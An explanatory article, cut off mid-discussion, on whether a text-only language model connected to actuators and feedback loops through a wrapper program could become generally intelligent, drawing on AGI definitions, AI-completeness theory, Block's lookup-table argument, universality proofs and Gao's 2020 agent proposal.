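# Could a text-only language model become a general intelligence by being connected to actuators and feedback loops?

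## What exactly is claimed?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on models of this kind. Such a model can give good instructions for making coffee but cannot make it, because it only produces text. People disagree about how much this matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to match people across most or all cognitive tasks. Some argue that a model good enough at answering questions already has everything that general intelligence requires, and that engineers need only connect its output to tools or robots and feed the results back. Others think that intelligence depends on senses and a body, and that no amount of text can make up for the lack of them.

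### From text to action

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

p(next token | all tokens so far)

A small program then picks one token, usually at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. After "The kettle is", likely continuations include "on", "boiling" and "empty". If the program picks "boiling", the next round starts from "The kettle is boiling". The cycle ends when the program picks a special end marker. The same process produces poems, proofs, computer programs and lists of motor positions.

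A text-only model trains on text, including program code, and takes in and produces only text. A multimodal model also takes in images, sound or video. Developers usually add sight with an image encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into strings of numbers, which the model receives alongside the word tokens. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this to its V4-Flash model in August 2026. According to IlSoftware.it's *DeepSeek V4 sorprende con la visione* (2026), the company added an encoder and a module that adapts the encoder's output to the language network, then trained the combined model further on images. The service shrinks each picture to about 800 by 800 pixels, which takes up roughly 384 tokens.

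Text is arguably a sense in its own right for language models. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, that people read text only through their eyes, or through their fingertips in braille, while a model receives it directly as tokens. Converting text to tokens loses information, and models' trouble with spelling is one sign of this.

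An actuator is anything that turns a signal into a change in the world, such as the heating element in an electric kettle or, in software, a command that a computer executes. A model's output channel is the route by which its text reaches an actuator. If a phone app switches the kettle on whenever it receives the message "kettle on", the app and its message format are the channel, and anything that can send text can use it.

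A feedback loop carries the result of an action back to whatever chooses the next action. Someone filling a glass at the tap watches the water rise and turns off the tap before the glass overflows. Engineers call this closed-loop control. A toaster on a timer is open-loop because it heats for a set time, even if the bread is burning.

An ordinary piece of software, called a wrapper program, connects these parts. It gives the model a description of the situation, executes the reply, reports the result and repeats the cycle. For a text-only model, the description has to be in words or numbers, which is easy for the temperature of the water and much harder for the state of a kitchen counter.

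### Three claims in one

The thesis about actuators and feedback loops contains three claims, and people often offer evidence for one as if it supported the others.

- Claim A: a sufficiently powerful question answerer is already generally intelligent. This concerns an ideal system, so tests of today's models cannot settle it directly.
- Claim B: a wrapper program can turn the model's answers into action.
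- Claim C: present failures are capability limits and not modality limits. A capability limit is a failure that a better model with the same inputs would overcome. A modality limit calls for another kind of input, output or training data.

Claim B already holds in software, whatever one thinks of claim A. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a benchmark in which a model does jobs on a computer by typing commands, and DeepSeek's text-only V4-Flash scored 82.7 on it, according to IlSoftware.it. Changing files and running programs this way doesn't require V4-Flash to be generally intelligent. A much weaker model in the same wrapper would also act, but it would do the jobs badly.

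It is also possible for claim A to be true and claim B false. Imagine an oracle, meaning a system that only answers when asked and takes no action itself, which gives a perfect answer to any question in thirty seconds. Now try to use it to balance a broom on an open palm. The hand has to correct itself several times a second, and the broom will be on the floor before the first answer arrives. (One could ask the oracle to write a fast balancing program instead, and this is a serious reply. But it changes what the wrapper asks for, and it works only if the program needs no advice while it runs.)

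Claim C can be false while claims A and B are true. Suppose a gripper has to pick up ripe peaches and nobody has ever written down how hard one can squeeze them. An ideal answerer would know the force, and a wrapper could send it to the gripper, so the example is consistent with claims A and B. But a larger model trained on the same text would still not know the force, while a few minutes with a touch sensor might supply it. Claim C can also be true while claim A is false. This would happen if better models overcame every failure seen today but even the ideal answerer lacked something general intelligence requires, such as the ability to keep what it learned yesterday.

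Weak capability can easily be mistaken for an inability to act. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* calculates that an agent that goes wrong on 15% of its steps finishes a twenty-step job less than 4% of the time, while one that goes wrong on 5% finishes it about 36% of the time. The calculation assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake, which is rather pessimistic. Still, both agents have the same wrapper and senses, and differ only in the model's error rate.

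One version of the thesis, from robotics, could be refuted by an experiment. It holds that a model never trained on robot data can operate any robot, without practice, at least as well as a human teleoperator. A teleoperator steers the same robot by remote control, which makes the comparison sensible because the person and the model use the same joints and cameras, so a clumsy gripper handicaps them equally.

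People usually imagine this test with a model trained on images as well as text. A text-only model faces a harder version, since something has to describe the camera picture to it in words. "No robot data" is also hard to guarantee, because large text collections contain robot manuals and control code. Passing the test would strongly support claim B in the physical world. Failure would do little to weaken claim A, and it would leave open whether the cause was weak capability or a missing modality.

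### What counts as general intelligence

Whether a model that fails such a test can still be an AGI depends on the definition. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading systems on performance (how well they do compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they can do). To reach their "competent" level, a system must outperform half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, summarises their view that the ability to act physically makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI. By this definition, a text-only model could qualify if the range of things people do in text is wide enough.

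The survey also reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object to Morris and colleagues' division of systems into narrow and general, and propose five levels of generality instead. On such a scale, a model without sensors or actuators might rank below the same model with them, and nobody would have to decide whether adding them had made it general.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to measure a text-only model's handicap. It defines AGI as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten equally weighted domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. A score of 100% signifies AGI. The score includes sight and hearing but leaves out motor skills and touch, because it is meant to measure the mind and not its actuators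 or sensors.

The table compares their scores for two OpenAI models with the most a text-only model could score. Based on their weights, that maximum excludes visual processing, auditory processing and the 8 points of working memory that involve pictures or sound.

| Domain (10% each) | Text-only ceiling | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 10 | 6 | 10 |
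| Mathematics | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 72 | 27 | 57 |

The ceiling for a text-only model is actually below 72, because the speed tests include naming the colour of an image, picking the angriest of several voices and drawing circles with a mouse. Excluding those three lowers it to 69. Excluding the tests that involve recalling the plot of a film and naming the objects in a slideshow lowers it a little further. So a text-only model cannot be an AGI under this definition, however clever it becomes.

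GPT-5 is multimodal, and 12 of its 57 points come from pictures and sound. A text-only model with the same skill in text would therefore score 45. A better text-only model could gain at most 27 of the missing 55 points, including ten for storing new long-term memories. The other 28 would require vision and hearing. On this measure, limited capability and limited modalities accounted for almost equal shares of the 2025 model's missing points, so claim C was about half right. Models have improved since then, which reduces the 27 points but not the 28.

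One reasonable objection to the weights is that a well-educated adult who could neither see nor hear would be limited to much the same score, yet few people would say that person lacked general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their weights are one choice among many, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores as well as the total.

A second difficulty is deciding whether to test the model alone or together with everything attached to it. A wrapper could send each picture to a separate captioning program and pass the caption to the text-only model, which would then score some of the points for vision. Hendrycks and colleagues distrust such workarounds, and call a model's reliance on a search engine in place of memory a "capability contortion" that hides the underlying weakness. Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate the whole system, including its built-in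 tools, though they admit that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator.

Testing models with tools instead of without them can reverse their ranking. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, OhmyNews reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 56.3 without tools and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scores 36.8. With search and code execution, Claude scores 63.6 and DeepSeek 63.9. Both models accept images, but the point also applies to text-only models. Since the thesis is about a model plus a wrapper, a fair test should include the wrapper.

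The Google DeepMind framework is harder to apply to a text-only model. Its ten faculties include perception, with detailed treatment of sight and hearing, and generation, which covers the control of "a body or robotic actuators". Burnell and colleagues hold that a system that lags behind people in any one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. In a footnote, though, they allow that a system may not need every form of perception to behave intelligently. The first claim would rule out a text-only model from the start, but the footnote leaves open whether one could qualify.

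The coffee test leaves less room for argument. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should enter an average American home and work out how to make coffee: find the machine, the coffee and a mug, add water and push the right buttons. A text-only model fails on its own because it cannot enter the home. With a robot and a wrapper it might pass, and the thesis predicts that it eventually will. It could also talk a person through the job over the phone, but then the person would do all the seeing, handling and fine control, which are the abilities in dispute.

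A definition of AGI can include a physical task without requiring it. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus described AGI as intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's or better. According to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which tabulates rival definitions, Marcus asked for a single system that succeeds in at least three of five tasks, only one of which was Wozniak's kitchen test. Outside universities, a common informal standard is the remote worker, someone an employer could hire without ever meeting. This standard excludes physical work but still involves using a screen, and a model that cannot see a screen can do only the part of the job that reaches it as text or code.

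### Which leading models are still text-only

By late 2026 few language models are text-only. Flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have accepted images since 2023 or 2024. Developers of open-weight models, who publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, kept releasing text-only models for longer.

The most prominent text-only model left is GLM-5.3, from Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists it under text generation. Its successor, GLM-5.4, has vision and was released on 23 November, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026) reports that Z.ai intends to publish the GLM-5.4 weights only after finishing its safety work, so at the end of November the flagship that people could download was still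 GLM-5.3. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash already takes text, images and video, and TechNode calls it the first natively multimodal model in the GLM-5 series.

In September DeepSeek (2026) also released V4.1-Flash "with native visual understanding" and began to phase out V4-Pro, its text-only flagship, sending V4-Pro's traffic to the new model. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), a survey of open releases, lists a new vision model from Nvidia. OhmyNews notes that Tencent's Hy4 and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max Preview accept images too.

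In an August 2026 experiment, DeepSeek gave V4-Flash an image encoder, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 barely changed, from 82.7 to 83.9. This is rough evidence that sight adds little to typing commands into a computer. Physical work, such as work in a kitchen, is different, and the evidence there is harder to interpret because most recent robot experiments use models that accept images. A successful experiment of this kind supports claim B, that a wrapper can turn answers into action, but it does not show that a text-only model could have done the same.

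## Would a system that could answer any question already be generally intelligent?

The idea behind claim A is older than language models. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing wanted a "fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities", and typing hides the voice and the body. The judge may ask for a sonnet, a sum or a chess move, but may not demand a practical demonstration, so a contestant can claim to be strong without having to prove it.

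Turing thought that questions and answers could bring in almost any field of human activity. He also thought a machine could be taught even if it had no legs and could not go out and fill the coal scuttle. The case of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, convinced him that teaching works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. Keller could touch, smell and taste, though, so she is an imperfect model for a machine that receives only text. Turing also described the opposite approach of giving a machine the best sense organs money can buy and teaching it English by pointing at things. He thought people should try both.

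A machine could win this game and still be unable to make a cup of coffee. Showing that good answers are also enough for action requires a further argument, part of which comes from the theory of computation.

### Problems as hard as all the others

Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s by analogy with "NP-complete". NP problems are those whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as filling in a very large sudoku grid. An NP problem is NP-complete if a computer can quickly translate every other NP problem into it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all NP problems. Erik Mueller's 1987 dissertation on daydreaming applied this idea to AI, claiming that whoever solved one AI-complete problem could solve all the rest. Most people used the term loosely. The *AI-complete* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang,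 describes such problems as "just too hard" and gives the examples of seeing and using language as well as a human does.

What the analogy lacked was the translation step. Yampolskiy (2012), in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, tried to supply it. He imagined a "human oracle", a function with the combined abilities of all human minds, which takes in a string of characters and returns another. A problem is AI-complete, by his definition, if it meets two conditions:

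1. The human oracle can solve it.
2. A computer can translate every other problem the oracle can solve into it, in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

Question answering meets both conditions. Any problem the oracle can solve can be converted by using its input as the question and the oracle's output as the answer. Yampolskiy adds that questions must be able to carry information from earlier ones. Without that requirement, he thought, machines of the day could nearly do the task already, such as IBM's Watson, which had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Chess does not meet both conditions because a starting position on an ordinary board cannot hold enough information to encode other problems.

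The proof is short because the class is defined to include only problems that can be stated as text input and text output, so answering text with text covers all of it. The class can include problems involving images, since a string of numbers can encode an image, but it can't include swimming.

### Predicting text

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney argued for claim A from prediction. Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, observed that answering "What are roses?" and completing "Roses are ___" seem to draw on the same knowledge of the world. Mahoney (2009), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, set the argument out in full. Let P(s) be the probability that people would write the string s. Then for a question q and an answer a,

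P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

where qa is the question followed by the answer. If people write "What colour is the sky?" with probability 10 in a trillion, and the same words followed by "Blue" with probability 8 in a trillion, then "Blue" is the answer 80% of the time. A machine that could compute P for every string would answer each question exactly as often in each way as people do. No judge could tell it from a person. In reality people differ, which makes things easier for the machine, because the judge expects some variation.

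Mahoney proposed file compression as a test for artificial intelligence. A compressor needs about log₂(1/p) bits to store a word it predicted with probability p, so a word with probability one half takes 1 bit and a word with probability 1 in 1,024 takes 10. Better predictions therefore make smaller files. In 1999 the best of seven programs needed 1.86 bits per character for *Alice in Wonderland*, while experiments with people guessing the next letter suggested that English needs at most 1.3. Developers train language models to minimise the same quantity, usually counted per token.

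A perfect predictor of human text would imitate human writers, though, so it couldn't answer every question correctly. It would usually get a question wrong if most people do. If a text breaks off just before the result of a coin toss, the best possible predictor can only give each outcome a 50% chance. Mahoney also limits the argument to text, excluding vision and robotics. He thinks people can learn from words anything that words can test, as a blind person learns that the sky is blue. Swimming or recognising a particular face takes more than words, but he sees no way to test those abilities in words either. This is a good defence of a text-only test, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a machine to have physical skills such as swimming.

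Mahoney does cite one result that covers action. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, modelled an agent and its environment as two idealised computers that exchange messages, and the environment also sends the agent rewards. He proved that the agent's best strategy is to guess that the environment is running the shortest program consistent with everything it has sent so far. So an ideal predictor, plus a rule for choosing the action with the highest predicted reward, acts as well as anything could. The website of the *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, which pays prizes for compressing a large sample of Wikipedia, gives the same reason for caring about compression. No computer can find the shortest program in every case, so the result describes an ideal. Hutter's agent also receives observations and rewards at every step, so it has a feedback loop from the start.

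### From answers to actions

An agent only ever has to decide what to do next, and a system that could answer any question could answer that one.

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of such a task. It consists of:

- a set of states the world can be in;
- a set of actions;
- a probability P(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward R(s, a) for doing so.

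"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action and not on how the world got there. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the best policy earns the highest expected total reward. For a task that eventually ends, the value of a state under the best policy is

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states. The best action is whichever a gives the maximum.

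An agent can use a question-answering system to choose its actions. At each step, it describes the current state, asks which action has the highest expected total reward, and carries out the answer. If the agent cannot see the whole state, the question has to include the full history of what it has observed and done. If every answer is correct, the agent follows the best policy, so in this sense a perfect answerer contains a perfect policy.

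In steering a car, for example, the state includes the car's position in its lane, its direction and speed, and the traffic nearby. The actions are steering wheel angles, and the reward might be a small penalty for straying from the middle of the lane and an enormous one for a crash. One question would be, "The car is 20 centimetres right of centre, pointing straight ahead at 90 kilometres an hour. Where should the wheel be?" The answer might be "two degrees left". At 10 decisions a second, the car travels 2.5 metres between questions, and a 30-minute drive requires 18,000 questions.

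None of the answers looks impressive. The system does not need to want to reach a destination, because the question specifies the reward. It also does not need to act unprompted, as a driver does, because an ordinary timer program can ask it a question ten times a second.

The proof covers only a system that answers every question correctly. A system that was right 99.99% of the time would have about a 17% chance of answering 18,000 questions without a mistake. Requiring no mistakes is too strict for driving, where a slightly wrong steering angle for a tenth of a second rarely matters, but it is about right for tasks such as cutting a diamond. How far a nearly perfect system falls short depends on how much error the task tolerates, which the reduction doesn't account for.

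### Costs, missing facts and experiments

Answering each question also takes computation. Suppose a description of the road takes 50 tokens. If that description captures the whole state, the questions for the drive total 900,000 tokens. If the answerer needs the full history each time, the last question alone is 900,000 tokens long and the total is about 8 billion, unless the software can reuse what the model has already read. The proof also assumes that answers are instant, but the car needs each one within a tenth of a second.

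Some facts are not in any text, such as which of two unlabelled jars in a particular kitchen holds sugar and which holds salt. But the reduction only requires the system to answer what to do next, and that question has a good answer even when the system doesn't know where the sugar is. Suppose a sweet cup of coffee is worth 1, a salty one −10 and an unsweetened one 0, and tasting a few grains subtracts 0.1. Guessing has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5, while tasting first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. So the right answer is "taste what is in the left jar", and the next question includes the result.

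Turing gave an example of a question that only an experiment can answer. He put a small program on the Manchester computer that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another number, and he defied anyone to predict its replies to new numbers from the replies they had already seen. Someone who cannot read the program has to type in the number and wait two seconds for the reply. Testing a new drug may take years, and even a perfect reasoner who could choose the best trial might still have to run it.

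"Any question" can therefore be read in two ways. An answerer that knew where the sugar was without looking would be omniscient, and no computer could be that. Even in pure logic, where there is nothing to look at, there are questions no computer can answer. The AI pioneer John McCarthy (2007), in the mailing-list discussion *AI-completeness*, suggested that it would be AI-complete to decide whether a sentence of first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, is valid. A machine that could do this, and could also find examples of whatever a true sentence says exists, would solve any problem that people can state in that language. But McCarthy notes that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can get it right for every sentence.

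On the weaker reading, the system gives the best answer the evidence so far allows. This is enough for the reduction if something can taste the sugar and report back. So once the argument for claim A has to cover action, it already relies on the sensors and feedback loops of claim B.

### What counts as sufficiently powerful

According to Claim A, a *sufficiently powerful* question answerer is generally intelligent. The word "sufficiently" may make the claim true by definition. Suppose a model passes every exam but plans a kitchen renovation badly. A defender can reply that the model wasn't sufficiently powerful. If defenders give this reply to every failure, no evidence could count against the claim.

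The philosopher Ned Block found a similar circularity in attempts to define intelligence as a disposition to give sensible answers. In an essay among the readings for the edX course *24.09x Minds and Machines*, he objects that "sensible" is itself a mental term, so the definition explains one mental notion by another.

Fixing the standard first avoids this problem. One could require that the system answer any written question at least as well as a skilled professional who has the same information and an hour to think. This definition leaves open whether the system could run a kitchen. How much is needed to establish claim A also depends on the definition of general intelligence, and the reduction is necessary only if that definition includes action.

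### A machine that looks everything up

A different objection grants the perfect answers and denies the intelligence. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, defends the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. His example is a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a judge could type, at every point in every possible conversation up to an hour long. Programmers might take the replies from what a certain Aunt Bertha would have said. The machine finds its place in the conversation and prints the stored line. It would pass an hour-long Turing test, and it does no more thinking than a telephone directory. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, traces the idea back to a sketch by Claude Shannon and McCarthy in 1956. (John Searle's Chinese room, which is about whether handling symbols can amount to understanding,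 is a separate argument.)

The table could hold actions instead of answers. If it listed the right steering angle for every possible history of a drive, it would steer perfectly. So if general intelligence requires a certain kind of inner process, neither perfect answers nor perfect driving can prove that a machine has it.

Shieber accepts this as a point of logic, then calculates how big the table would have to be, since its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He puts the storage capacity of the universe at 10²⁰⁰ bits, a deliberately generous estimate. English carries about one bit per character, so a table that size covers conversations of log₂(10²⁰⁰), or about 670, characters. That is about 140 words, which people can say in under a minute. If the capacity were a thousand orders of magnitude larger, the limit would rise to about 800 words.

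GPT-3, a text-only model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which take up roughly 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each. By the same calculation, a table of that size could cover every exchange of up to about 41 characters, or eight words. When a model of this size stays sensible for a page, it must be using a more compact method than looking everything up.

A system that answers questions well could still have memorised the answers to common ones, including those on a test. To address this, Shieber proposes sampling conversations at random from all possible ones. A machine that could handle fewer than half of them would have at most about a 1 in 500 chance of handling more than 75 out of 100. This only works if the sample is random, but benchmark questions are not a random sample, and many have been on the internet for years.

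Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its use of language rather than its inner workings. He compares it to a suitor reciting love poetry that a friend is whispering to him.

Whether the objection matters here depends on what kind of thing intelligence is. Shieber points out that a boy can fake a bad cold, because a cold has a hidden cause that he may not have, but nobody can fake fluency through an hour of perfect Italian conversation, because being able to converse that way is what fluency means. Defining AGI as the ability to match people across cognitive tasks treats it like fluency, so Block's machine would qualify if anyone could build it. Block's argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants to conclude that the answerer thinks, but it does not undermine the prediction that the answerer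 could do the work once connected.

### The Winograd schemas

People have also been wrong about which problems need general intelligence. In the mailing-list discussion *AI-completeness*, Joe Shipman (2007) suggested that if any existing formal game was AI-complete, Go was. Nine years later AlphaGo, a program that could only play Go, beat one of the world's best players.

Language is a better test of the idea. In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," "they" means the councilmen. Change "feared" to "advocated" and "they" means the demonstrators. Readers can't tell from the grammar, so they rely on knowing how councils and demonstrators behave. Terry Winograd devised the example in 1972. In 2012 Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed a test of such pairs, which he called Winograd schemas, as an improvement on Turing's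 test. He argued that they require common sense. A 2017 Scientific American article listed them first among possible replacements for Turing's test and placed human-level AI "very far in the future".

In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58% on pronoun questions adapted from literature. By 2019, a version of BERT, a text-only Google model, scored 90.1% on the original Winograd schemas after training on similar ones. GPT-3 reached 88.3% in 2020 without such training. People score between 92% and 96%. Neither model was generally intelligent by any usual standard, nor was the later and much stronger GPT-4.

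People believed that solving Winograd schemas required general intelligence because no other way to solve them was known, and then somebody found one. Nobody had ever shown that a system that could solve the schemas could solve anything else. By Yampolskiy's criterion, they were never good candidates, for the same reason as chess. A schema allows two answers, both about a pronoun, and there is no obvious way to put "where should the wheel be?" into that form. Unrestricted question answering has no such limit, so the history of the schemas is only weak evidence against claim A. It does give a reason not to infer general intelligence from a high score on one kind of question.

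The mathematician Timothy Chow (2007), who began the discussion of *AI-completeness*, used a looser definition. He called a problem AI-complete if the *methods* that produced its solver could also produce solvers for every other problem that requires intelligence, even if the solver itself was of no use elsewhere. GPT-3 came from training a large network to predict text, and developers went on to build far more general systems in the same way. Whether that method can reach every problem is still open, but under Chow's definition, solving the schemas was evidence of progress beyond resolving pronouns.

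### Counting the calls to the oracle

McCarthy wrote in the same discussion that nobody had proved anything to be AI-complete. A month earlier, *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) had presented a formal theory. It modifies the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by adding a human whom the machine can consult, and it classifies problems by how much of the work each does. In digitising a scanned book, for example, software might read most of the words and send only the smudged ones to a person. The fewer it sends, the less the task depends on human abilities. Unlike the informal notion of AI-completeness, this classification doesn't require deciding whether reading smudged words takes general intelligence.

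Yampolskiy summarises several versions of their human. In the simplest, the human recognises certain sets of strings in constant time. A more realistic version pairs each set L with a function f, and the human takes time f(n) to decide whether a string of length n belongs to L. In another version the human is right only with some probability p, and a further one allows for people doing better when paid.

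All of this applies to a language model, which is also slow, costly and sometimes wrong. Wang (2026), in *Computing with Stochastic Oracles in AI-Augmented Computation*, similarly describes a Turing machine that consults an oracle whose replies are random draws that depend on the context. The wrapper program corresponds to the Turing machine, and the language model to its oracle. If one counts the model's work as Shahaf and Amir count the human's, the half-hour drive takes 18,000 calls. A car with a conventional lane-keeping system that asks the model only what to do at junctions might need a few dozen. The informal notion of AI-completeness does not distinguish between these two cars.

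## How does a system that answers questions become one that acts?

In the driving example, an ordinary timer program described the car's position, sent the question and passed the answer to the steering wheel. A language model needs the same kind of go-between, and the wrapper program can be very short. In outline, a simple one reads:

```
history = the goal + the available commands + a description of the situation
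repeat at most 50 times:
    reply   = model(history)
    command = the command written in the reply
    if command is "finish": stop
    result  = the output of running the command, as text
    history = history + reply + result
```

Only the third line involves a neural network. The rest is ordinary programming.

Suppose a small program called brew.py works out how much coffee to use, at 7.5 grams a cup, rounded to the nearest gram. It comes with five automatic tests, and the goal is "One of the tests for brew.py fails. Fix the program." The loop might then run like this:

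| Round | Command in the reply | Result added to the history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | run the tests | 4 passed, 1 failed: 3 cups gave 22, expected 23 |
| 2 | show brew.py | `grams = int(7.5 * cups)` |
| 3 | change the line to `grams = round(7.5 * cups)` | file saved |
| 4 | run the tests | 4 passed, 1 failed: 3 cups gave 22, expected 23 |
| 5 | change the line to `grams = int(7.5 * cups + 0.5)` | file saved |
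| 6 | run the tests | 5 passed |
| 7 | finish | |

Three cups need 22.5 grams. The original program cuts off the fraction, which gives 22. The obvious fix, replacing `int` with `round`, also gives 22 because Python rounds a half to the nearest even number. That failure is now part of the history, so the model's next reply is a different fix. Someone who had pasted a chatbot's first suggestion into the file and stopped there would still have a broken program. Nothing in the job requires sight, so a text-only model can do all of it.

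The goal is a sentence at the top of the history. If someone changes it to "Translate the comments in brew.py into French", the same model and wrapper do a different job. The history also serves as the memory. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the wrapper stores the history and the model rereads it every round. When the history outgrows the longest input the model can take, the wrapper has to cut or summarise it, and the parts it cuts no longer affect the model's replies. The loop ends when the model writes "finish" or when the wrapper halts it after 50 rounds. The wrapper also determines which commands exist, so a reply that says "delete everything" has no effect if no such command is on the list.

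### Any algorithm, given a memory

The history does more than keep the model from repeating mistakes. In 2023 a typical language model could take in about 4,096 tokens at once. If the software always picks the most likely token, the same input always gives the same output, so the model amounts to a huge but finite table of inputs and outputs. Computer scientists call such a device a finite automaton. It can't do some simple tasks, such as checking whether the brackets match in a document of any length, because a long enough document can have more open brackets than it can keep track of.

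Schuurmans (2023) showed in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a memory outside the model removes this limit. The proof uses a Turing machine, which consists of a tape of symbols, a head that reads one cell of the tape at a time, and a small table of rules. The rules specify what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, based on the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other computer if its tape holds a description of that computer. Schuurmans used one of the smallest known universal machines, with 15 states and two symbols.

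The wrapper keeps the tape in a dictionary, a list of labelled values, and has a stored prompt for each state. At each step it inserts the symbol under the head into the prompt for the current state and sends it to the model, which was Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a text-only Google model. For example, if the machine is in state A and reads a 0, the rule is to write 0, move right and enter state B. The model's reply gives these actions as three short assignments, which the wrapper carries out by simple pattern matching. Schuurmans kept the wrapper this crude so that nobody could attribute the computing to it.

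Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state has the same rule for both symbols, which leaves 29 prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29 and got the right reply each time. Since the model was deterministic, it would always give the same replies, so the system simulates the universal machine exactly as long as the memory has room.

This proves that a model plus memory can run any algorithm, but it is almost no evidence of competence. The model contributed 29 correct replies, which a printed table with 29 rows could have supplied. A patient person with a pencil and enough paper can also carry out any algorithm, including ones they do not understand. Somebody else has to write the algorithm. Schuurmans reports that the method did not work with every model tried, that the prompts took a lot of adjusting, and that the model could not reliably follow an instruction of the form "if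 this, do that, otherwise do something else", which is one of the first things a beginner learns in programming.

A follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), shows that the external memory is unnecessary if the model can write without limit, because its own output can serve as the memory, arranged as a queue. Both results refute one objection to the thesis, that a network of fixed size is too limited in principle to carry out long computations.

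### Gao's proposal

A computer that can run any program still needs something to decide what to run. In August 2020, AI researcher Leo Gao's *Building AGI Using Language Models* proposed getting those decisions from GPT-3, a text-only model with no goals of its own and no memory of past conversations. Gao began, much as Mahoney did, by arguing that a network that predicts text has to master spelling and grammar first, and can then improve only by learning more about logic, human behaviour and how the world works.

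The obvious next step is to give the system a goal, such as acquiring as many paperclips as possible, and ask it for the best action. Gao expected poor answers, because the model could not take into account everything that might follow from each action. The proposal therefore breaks the decision into easier questions:

1. Ask the model to list things one could do in the present situation.
2. Describe a sequence of actions, such as spending $100 on the cheapest paperclips on eBay, and ask how many paperclips one would have afterwards.
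3. Repeat this for many sequences, using Monte Carlo tree search. This method, which AlphaGo also used, plays out imagined futures, averages their results and spends more effort on the branches that look promising.
4. Take the action with the best average, and ask the model to break it into smaller actions until each is small enough to write as program code, a typed command or a series of keypresses.

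The system would describe its situation in a passage of text, which the model would summarise and prune from time to time. Other software would turn screenshots and web pages into words. With five options at each of six steps, there are 15,625 possible plans, so the search has to sample them.

Gao called this plan a thought experiment and thought GPT-3 wasn't good enough at predicting the world to make it work. The plan depended on larger models being much better at this, and Gao said nobody knew how much better they had to be. Larger models have so far improved as the plan required.

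Imagining possible futures turned out to be less necessary. The loop that repaired brew.py gets the next command directly from the model and runs it to see what happens. This takes less work than imagining the consequences first, as long as a mistake wastes only a few seconds and is easy to undo. Imagining them would be more useful before placing an order on eBay, which is harder to undo.

### Tools, oracles and agents

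People were arguing about the step from answering to acting well before any model could act. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a research organisation that expected a future AGI to be an agent pursuing its own goal. He thought an AGI could instead be a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best and leaves the driver free to ignore it.

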